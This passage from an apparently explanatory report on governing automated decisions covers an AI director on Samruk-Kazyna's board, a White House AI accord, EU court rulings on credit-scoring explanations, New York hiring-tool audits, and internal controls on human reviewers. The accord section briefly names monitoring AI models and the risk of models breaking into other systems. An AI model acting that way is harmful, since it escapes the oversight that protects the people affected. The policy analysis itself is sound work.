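A few organisations have gone further and given an AI system a place on the board. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, added an "AI Observer" called Aiden Insight, which follows live discussions and offers analysis and recommendations. As an observer it has no vote, so the directors remain legally responsible for every decision.

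Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. The fund's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as having joined on 26 September 2025, alongside seven people, including the prime minister as chairman. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008, according to the fund's *Annual Report 2025*.

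By January 2026, SKAI had taken part in six meetings. The fund's head of digitalisation said that each meeting had between three and seven items, and that SKAI wrote a conclusion on each item before voting. It voted for nearly all of them, as did the other members, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). SKAI therefore cast between 18 and 42 votes, and there is little sign that any of them changed a result. This record gives no reason to think that SKAI made the board more independent, though the proposals may all have been sound, or managers may have withdrawn the weak ones in advance.

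The legal position of the AI on Samruk-Kazyna's board is doubtful. Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person (a human being) can be a director. The fund replied to a minority shareholders' association that a separate law governs it, under which its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Unicase's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), an analysis by a Central Asian law firm, points out that the separate law covers who elects the directors but sets no separate rules on who is eligible.

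The financial regulator agreed with the critics. In a reply that the shareholders' association published in January 2026, the regulator said that the requirement binds every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, it added that an independent director needs professional judgment and must bear personal responsibility. The fund had told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. But by mid-2026, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for the national railway company, described SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis" and did not count it among the four independent directors.

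Unicase also points out that somebody has to sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing, and that people choose the material SKAI receives. A court might treat this as delegation by a director, which Kazakh law forbids, and could then overturn a decision about issuing shares or borrowing money. The firm therefore advises investors to ask for written promises of compensation. The risk may be small, because only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against a decision, can challenge it, and the sole shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

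Even a valid vote would leave a gap in accountability. SKAI can explain a vote in writing, but a court can't fine it or ban it from other boards, and it has no reputation to protect. If it voted with a majority for an unlawful payment, only the human directors would have to answer for the decision. Freebairn knows of other boards that have given an AI system a seat and a vote, though he calls this "very uncommon".

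### What the White House accord asks of boards

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that each must also designate an independent board committee to receive the auditors' reports and ensure the company fixes the problems they identify.

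This would let an outside auditor's findings reach directors without every manager in between condensing them first. How much it helps depends on what the auditors test, and the accord sets no detailed standards for that. The accord is also voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The risks the accord lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, so it would not require anyone to check whether a credit model excludes recent arrivals.

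On 3 December, the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord could still have legal effects. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments like these can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. For signatories that are Delaware companies, a working committee would make it harder for shareholders to claim that the board had no system for monitoring AI risks. But it would also put the auditors' warnings in the directors' papers, where a shareholder could find them, so directors who did nothing could not claim they hadn't been warned.

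## Secrecy, and what affected people, regulators and courts can find out

A shareholder of the bank can ask to see the papers that went to its directors. The woman whose loan it refused usually has no such right, so she depends on what the bank chooses to tell her or must tell her by law. Companies give two main reasons for saying little: applicants who knew the criteria might game them, and competitors might copy the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that both risks can be real, but argue that secrecy can also hide a system designed to benefit the company at other people's expense.

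In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone relies on another party whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the companies that build and use decision systems as its agents. The public has an interest in who gets credit or medical care, and it can't tell from outside whether the decisions are any good. That remains true even though a private bank could object that it works for its shareholders, and company law would largely support it.

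### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two insurers each use a system to decide 1,000 claims worth $1,000 each, and each system gets 100 of them wrong.

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly denied | 50 | 90 |
| Invalid claims wrongly paid | 50 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Gain compared with deciding every claim correctly | $0 | $80,000 |

Both insurers could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But the second keeps $90,000 that it owes and pays out only $10,000 that it doesn't owe. Even if a tenth of the people it wrongly denied appealed and won, it would still be $71,000 ahead.

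Cofone and Strandburg call this pattern of mistakes a system's error profile. It includes how often the system wrongly refuses people, how often it wrongly favours them, and whether either rate differs between social groups. Their example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often harmed black defendants and more often helped white ones.

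An uneven profile doesn't prove misconduct. Criminal courts are supposed to let ten guilty people go free rather than punish one innocent person, and a food aid agency should probably accept some undeserved payments to avoid refusing families who need help. The second insurer is harder to defend, since a wrongful denial can hurt a patient far more than a wrongful payment hurts the company.

However, the number of errors can mislead. Cofone and Strandburg expect random errors to be symmetric, but this is true only of error rates. If 900 of the 1,000 claims are valid and the system gets 10% of each kind wrong, it will wrongly deny 90 claims and wrongly pay 10, even though its error rates don't favour the insurer. If only 500 are valid, the same error counts mean that it denies 18% of valid claims and pays 2% of invalid ones, which is much more suspicious. A regulator therefore needs the rates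 as well as the counts. The insurer gains $80,000 in both cases, so it has little financial reason to correct the errors even if it never intended them.

### When secrecy is justified

By gaming, Cofone and Strandburg mean changing one's behaviour to look more eligible than one is. They say disclosure creates a serious risk of this only under four conditions:

1. The criterion is an imperfect stand-in for what the company really wants to know.
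2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change does not make them truly more eligible.

A credit applicant can't change her age, so telling her that age counts does no harm. If she learns that card balances count and pays hers off, she has probably become a better risk. Cofone and Strandburg also imagine a charity that wants employees devoted to community service. Anyone could meet a requirement of ten hours of volunteering in a weekend or two, but the charity could safely publish a requirement of ten hours a week over five years, because hardly anyone would volunteer that much just to get the job.

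Some systems meet all four conditions. If an insurer revealed that it checks only claims above $1,000 for fraud, dishonest customers would claim $999. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret system that people could game if they knew how it worked is sometimes the best available, because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build.

The argument from trade secrecy is strongest for an accurate commercial system that was expensive to develop, since a competitor could copy it without paying for the research. It is weak for a system that produces many false positives and false negatives, because there is little worth copying, and weaker if the company's advantage comes from data it collected in the normal course of business. Competitors can normally buy a product and take it apart, which limits how long its maker can keep a secret. They can't do this with a credit model, because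 its results are scattered among thousands of applicants. Secrecy may therefore protect the model for much longer than its developer needs to recover the investment.

### Disclosure in stages

Cofone and Strandburg propose that companies disclose more only when there are signs of a problem. A company would first publish its error profile and its outcomes for different groups, which would be of almost no use to a competitor or a dishonest applicant. If the figures were lopsided and the company could not justify them, it would have to disclose more, such as what the designers set the system to optimise and where the training data came from.

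If people might exploit some details, the company could disclose them only to an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court, which would keep them confidential. The second insurer might satisfy a regulator by showing that 900 of its claims were valid. Otherwise, an auditor could examine whether the designers had given wrongful denials less weight than wrongful payments. Cofone and Strandburg warn that intermediaries have interests of their own, so it matters who pays the auditor.

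The first stage may be the hardest, because it requires knowing which decisions were wrong. An insurer's own doctors might be inclined to agree with it when they re-examine a sample of claims, and a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a company's failure to produce an error profile for an important system is a warning sign, and that a regulator might ban the system for that reason. They add that outcomes for different groups are visible even when errors are not. For example, anyone with the records can count how many recent arrivals the bank approved. But a difference in approval rates could reflect bias, a real difference in risk, or both.

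### Finding out that there was an automated decision

Affected people rarely find out what kinds of errors a system makes, or how often. They can sometimes get information about their own case, but first they need to know that a system was involved. A bank's letter declining an application looks the same whether an employee or a model made the decision.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell people about decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". A bank that refuses a customer could avoid this duty by pointing to an employee who approved the refusal. Two companies could also divide the work so that neither has to explain the decision, as nearly happened in Germany.

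A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

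The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she then went to court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not be able to explain it because it did not have the information.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to its client.

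The ruling depends on how the lender uses the score, so it should also help applicants when an employee approves refusals without examining them. Its effect is less clear if the employee overrules the score in, say, one case in ten. Oddly, the more carefully a reviewer examines an application, the weaker the applicant's right to an explanation of the score becomes, because the decision is no longer solely automated.

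OQ had complained in October 2018, so she waited more than five years for this answer. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether an exception in German law permits such scoring. The ruling does not bind courts in the UK, which amended its own version of the rule in 2025.

### Getting an explanation

A person who knows which company to ask may still get an answer she can't use. An Austrian mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what happened when she asked for the reasons.

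The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. It had told CK that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this was not enough. Its decision was final and enforceable, but the company provided nothing further. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought the company had done enough.

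CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that CK needed her data, the formula, the value the company had given her on each factor and the ranges that received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court already had reason to doubt the company's account, because the score the company had sent CK suggested very good credit, but the actual assessment treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

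In February 2025, the CJEU confirmed that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the bank might tell the woman that she would have been approved without the missed payment. If the missed payment was someone else's, she would then see the mistake.

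The CJEU also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did. An authority that has seen the real calculation can also check whether it matches the explanation sent to the customer, if it has staff who can understand the material.

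This is close to what Cofone and Strandburg recommend, and they cite the ruling when discussing independent audits. But the ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court had told Dun & Bradstreet that its explanation was inadequate. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so CK still needed a court in Vienna to decide what the company had to give her.

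### Reasons that do not depend on automation

In the US, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. This rule comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it avoids disputes about whether a decision was solely automated. The lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Lenders generally list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with their limits.

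Such a list can reveal an error in the applicant's file, but it need not show what change would have led to approval. The simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov showed that the order of the reasons can also depend on which borrowers the lender compares her with. The rule covers only credit, and no general federal law requires US employers to give rejected job applicants a reason.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a broader right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers certain high-risk systems, including those that score credit applicants and screen job candidates, when the decision has a serious adverse effect. The decision need not be solely automated, so an applicant would keep this right even if a human reviewer had examined her file carefully. The article applies only where other EU law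 does not already provide such a right.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the act's definition of high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed the rules for those systems. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. People refused a loan or a job therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Article 86 does not cover AI in regulated products.

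### Asking someone to reconsider

An explanation is useful mainly if someone with the power to change the decision will listen to the reply. When the GDPR allows an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Many people don't contest decisions because the amount at stake is small or the company seems unlikely to reverse the decision. Very few patients appeal insurance denials, for example, even though most appeals succeed.

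Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these rights in court. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that the employees' involvement was more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions that Uber had to explain.

In related rulings, the court also ordered explanations of systems that affected drivers' work and pay, including Uber's methods for assigning journeys and setting prices, and the scores Ola used to estimate how likely a driver was to commit fraud. The court did not accept that trade secrecy justified withholding all of this. But in October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not fully complied in the deactivation case and owed €584,000 in penalties.

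Under the Uber ruling, the company could not escape its duties just by showing that an employee had been involved in the decision. To defend such a decision, it would need evidence of what the employee had examined.

California's privacy regulator wrote a similar idea into its rules on automated decisions, which it completed in 2025. The rules cover important decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A company must tell people before it uses such a system, explain the system's logic and output on request and, with several exceptions, let them opt out. It does not have to reveal trade secrets. The rules apply when technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has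 the authority to change the decision.

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed an act covering similar decisions. The act would give people who were refused a job, a loan or another important service a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

### Going to court

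Someone dissatisfied with the company's response can sue, but few people would spend years on a dispute over a refused phone contract. CK's contract was worth €120 a year, which would not pay for many hours of a lawyer's time. She and OQ both started with a complaint to a regulator, and the drivers had a union's support.

In the United States, a claimant can use discovery to demand a company's internal documents, but normally only if her lawsuit survives the company's first attempt to have it dismissed. To survive, the lawsuit has to allege specific facts about a system she has never seen. The applicants suing Workday met a similar problem later in their case, when the company argued that they could not show its AI features had affected most of them.

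Courts can protect trade secrets without refusing disclosure altogether. Cofone and Strandburg describe protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers and experts read confidential material but forbid them to share it. A judge can also examine the most sensitive documents alone. These measures may be enough to decide one person's claim fairly. But the public learns little from sealed documents, and other applicants may never find out that the same system refused them.

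### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to disclose some information about the automated tools they use to choose among candidates for jobs or promotion, even if no one sues. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

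The auditor compares the tool's selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.7. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool rejected qualified women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley sued Workday.

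Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, since the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters look at a score "among other things" can decide that it is exempt without telling anyone. It also has a reason to do so, because a rejected applicant could use a bad ratio in a discrimination lawsuit. The fines are small by comparison, at no more than $1,500 per violation.

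The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, although candidates who never received a notice had little reason to complain. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised this approach. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

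The researchers called the situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover. The city could make the difference visible by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims to be exempt, why.

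## Controls that keep a person answerable, and the evidence that they work

If New York City made every large employer declare its hiring tools, an employer could still truthfully report that an employee reviews each rejection, even if she has neither the time nor the power to change one. The usefulness of her review depends on controls inside the company, and the evidence that these controls work varies widely.

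### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

1. **Causal power.** She can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no power.
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
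3. **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and then do it. Someone who is exhausted, or whose work is too dull to hold anyone's attention, may not be able to.
4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The test of whether anyone could have changed the decision is a test of causal power, and a person needs epistemic access to explain it. A company that disciplines a reviewer who had neither is using her as a moral crumple zone.

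The conditions come from a conceptual argument and do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues regard this vagueness as essential because a factory robot and a university admissions tool have different requirements. There is some experimental support for the link between the conditions and responsibility. In a study of people overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. These findings concern participants' perceptions, not how many crashes they prevented.

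Making reviewers answerable can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may accept outputs she doubts because she can't think of a good enough explanation. The bank could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons on a random sample of the outputs she accepts, so that agreeing with the model isn't always less work.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

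The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between vendor and deployer. Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, covers how the vendor designs a high-risk system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer uses it. The table compares the two articles with the four conditions, mostly following the analysis by Sterz and colleagues.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
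|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can override the output and stop the system, and has the necessary authority | How many cases she must handle |
| Epistemic access | She can understand the system's limits and interpret its output, and has the necessary competence and training | Whether she understands the inputs |
| Self-control | She can stay aware of automation bias | Fatigue and boredom |
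| Fitting intentions | Almost nothing directly | Targets and conflicts of interest |

A rule that reviewers may override only 3% of recommendations would arguably conflict with the duty to give them authority, but a bonus for clearing cases quickly might not. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the act's focus on vendors because automation bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They add that the duty concerning awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that the act also lacks provisions on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last.

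Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them along with other high-risk rules, until December 2027 for credit and hiring. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore avoid these duties for as long as it keeps the model.

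The EDPS's more practical *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists twelve wrong assumptions about oversight. Five assume that the conditions above are met: that reviewers have the authority to decide, have a way to override the system, know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. Another is that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. The bank's new credit model refused nearly all recent arrivals without flagging their cases as unusual.

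A company can convince itself that it meets all twelve points without checking any of them. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often assume that an organisational chart proves oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anybody reads the files. The following controls can do more than a chart, but they have drawbacks.

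| Control | What it does | Test it mainly serves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Measures how many mistakes reviewers catch | Could anyone have changed it? | Reviewers' time |
| Random samples | Estimates how many decisions were wrong | Can anyone find out what happened? | Experienced staff |
| System owner | Gives one person power over the whole process | Could anyone have changed it? | A manager's time |
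| Decision logs | Preserve the inputs, the output and the review | Can anyone find out what happened? | Storage and privacy risks |
| Automatic limits | Stop a system that exceeds a set size or rate | Could anyone have changed it? | Delays to sound decisions |
| Independent model testing | Examines how and where the model fails | Can anyone explain why? | Slower launches |
| Named senior manager | Identifies who faces the consequences | Does anyone have to answer for it? | Legal advice and records |

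### Planting errors

Seeded-error testing directly measures how well a reviewer catches errors. A manager takes applications whose correct outcome is known, introduces an error into the recommendation or the data, and mixes them with real cases. She then counts how many the reviewer catches and removes the planted cases before they take effect.

If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 60%. Chance alone could have made her score higher or lower, so the estimate needs a range. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula gives

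[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which is about 46% to 72%. If the model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, she would therefore leave about 40 errors uncorrected, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54. With 120 catches out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. At 12 minutes a case, the extra 150 cases would take her another 30 hours.

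The manager also has to count mistaken overrides, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the planted errors. If the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors, she corrects 60 of the 100 wrong decisions. She therefore improves on the model only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 60 of the 900 correct ones.

Airports have used this method for years, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The results can mislead, however, because people may miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the bank plants many errors, reviewers may start to expect them, and the test will make normal review look better than it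 is. Planting one error per 100 cases would be more realistic, but a reviewer who handles 35 cases a day would need about seven months to see 50 planted errors.

Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of. The bank might plant wrong incomes and mixed-up files for years without learning how its model treats recent arrivals.

### Checking a random sample

Reviewing a random sample of past decisions can reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated. It also covers refusals that nobody appealed, which are missing from complaint figures.

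Suppose the bank refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applicants, and experienced employees re-examine 200 of the refusals. At 12 minutes each, this takes 40 hours, whereas re-examining all 4,000 would take 800. If the employees find ten mistakes, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a range of about 3% to 9%, or roughly 110 to 360 wrongful refusals among the 4,000. The employees should reach their own view before seeing the model's score because, as Sterz and colleagues describe, an initial score can act as an anchor, making people notice the facts that fit it.

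The sample could also have exposed the problem with recent arrivals. They were only a tenth of the applicants but made up 940 of the 4,000 refusals under the new model, so about 47 of them would appear in a sample of 200 refusals. An alert employee might well ask why there were so many. If the bank sampled only cases that the model marked as uncertain, it could miss all the refused recent arrivals.

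Even a careful employee can't tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse. On the figures in the credit example, lending to someone with the woman's 7.1% risk of default would cost the bank about £55 on average, so 200 such loans would cost about £11,000 if the model is right. Two hundred loans are too few to distinguish a risk of 7.1% from one of 6%, but they would probably reveal an estimate that was more than double the true risk.

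Sampling is much cheaper than reviewing every case, but it doesn't protect the 3,800 refused applicants outside the sample. The bank could use what it learns to correct similar cases, if it is willing to reopen them.

### Owning a system instead of approving cases

Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum depends on two conditions, that every decision needs its own approval and that nobody answers for the whole batch. A company can avoid the second by making one person responsible for the system, including its error rate. At the bank, that person would need the power to change the cut-off, hire reviewers and switch the model off.

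Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over weeks and can redesign or retrain the system. They also include a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. They would require companies to assign these roles explicitly, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The proposal comes from discussions among researchers, though, not from a trial comparing companies with and without a system owner.

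A small study suggests why approving individual outputs is a poor substitute for other controls. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. Their opinions don't show which approach catches more errors, but reviewers who find their work pointless are less likely to keep doing it carefully.

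Naming a system owner makes it easier to identify who could have changed a policy and who should answer for it. But the owner might know that 5% of refusals are wrong without being able to explain any of them, so applicants would still need someone to examine their cases. The role is also of little use without the power to change the system. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. A manager who is not allowed to switch off a profitable model is in much the same position as a reviewer with only 101 seconds.

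### Keeping a record

The bank has to record the data and model version it needs to reconstruct a refusal. It also has to record when the reviewer opened the file, which documents she looked at, what she decided and why. Otherwise, no one can tell from the log whether her review was careful or nominal. At Cigna, figures on the time doctors spent per claim revealed the problem.

Under *Article 26*, deployers must keep the automatically generated logs of a high-risk system for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. Banks must keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. For other companies, six months is short. The patient whom Cigna refused to cover for a $350 blood test waited seven months for an outside reviewer to find in his favour, and a rejected job applicant may not learn about the software until a lawsuit makes the news. The logs also need not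 include anything about the work of the person who reviews the system's output, because Article 26 covers only what the system generates.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends an auditable record for AI agents that runs from the source data to the final effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

Detailed logs are cheap to store, but they contain personal data that someone could steal, and employees may resent a record of every document they open. Logs also prevent nothing by themselves, and they are of little use if nobody samples them or tests whether an investigator could reconstruct a decision from them. The bank could pick ten refusals from last year and ask a colleague who wasn't involved to explain each one from the logs.

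### Limits that work without a person

Where a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, a company can set limits in advance. Share trading has the most developed rules of this kind, and regulators introduced most of them after the Flash Crash of 2010.

In the United States, the SEC adopted a rule that November requiring brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. Exchanges now also pause trading in a share when its price moves too far from its recent average. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. They also require a firm's system to disable an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. This makes a particular person accountable for the decision to continue.

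A limit works only if it is connected to the system it is meant to stop. The SEC's rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software went wrong in 2012. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the software sending the orders.

An accident at Citigroup in London allows a rough comparison between automatic limits and warnings. In May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up window had contained 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. UK regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024, and the FCA noted that no control had rejected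 the whole order. The automatic controls stopped only part of the order, but unlike the warnings, they didn't depend on the trader noticing the mistake.

Limits also stop legitimate activity. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds were trading well below the value of the shares they held, and the pauses may have made it harder for traders to correct those prices.

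Trading limits work partly because erroneous orders are often enormous or very fast, whereas a wrongful refusal of credit looks like any other refusal. The bank could halt its model if refusals rose by half in a day, but this limit would have missed the problem because the new credit model refused exactly as many people as the old scorecard. A limit on changes within groups of applicants would have stopped the model when approvals of recent arrivals collapsed. Limits on volume make more sense where a company can suddenly do far more than before. At 12 minutes per denial, a doctor could sign 35 in seven hours. If Cigna's software had set that as the daily limit, no doctor could have signed 50 in ten seconds, and Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors or pay more claims.

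### Testing models before and after launch

Banks have rules about who checks a model besides the people who built it, while most companies decide this informally. In 2011, US regulators issued influential guidance calling for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to object and have the influence to get changes made.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own principles for how banks manage their models since May 2024. A bank should list all its models, rank them by importance and complexity, and have independent staff test them before use and regularly afterwards. If testing finds a weakness, the bank can restrict how employees use the model. A bank that buys a model should check that it has been tested to the same standard as the bank's own models. A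 named senior manager should be responsible for the whole arrangement. The principles formally apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so they do not cover many smaller lenders.

These rules meet the test about explanation better than any other control here, because they create employees whose job is to find out how a model behaves. They cost money and can delay a launch by months. Evidence that they prevent harm is harder to find, and one prominent failure happened soon after the US guidance appeared. In January 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring risk in a trading portfolio. A spreadsheet behind it divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look much smaller. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on the portfolio that year, though mistakes in the trading itself mattered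 more than the spreadsheet. The reviewers were formally independent, but they were under pressure to approve the model quickly and lacked the power and time to review it properly.

The testers in the credit example also had no power to withhold approval. If they could have withheld it until someone answered their paragraph on recent arrivals, the head of credit risk could not have avoided the issue by leaving that paragraph out of a summary.

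### Naming a senior manager

The UK's Senior Managers Regime deals with the last of the four tests. It has applied to banks since 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities, and a bank must also keep a map of how these fit together. A regulator can fine or ban her if the bank breaks the rules in her area and the regulator proves that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken.

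The manager has to be able to show what she did to control the risk, but she doesn't have to understand every calculation or approve individual loans. The regime therefore gives her a personal reason to commission samples, planted errors and independent tests, and also to collect documents that would look good in an investigation. In July 2025, the UK government said it wanted to halve the regime's burden on firms.

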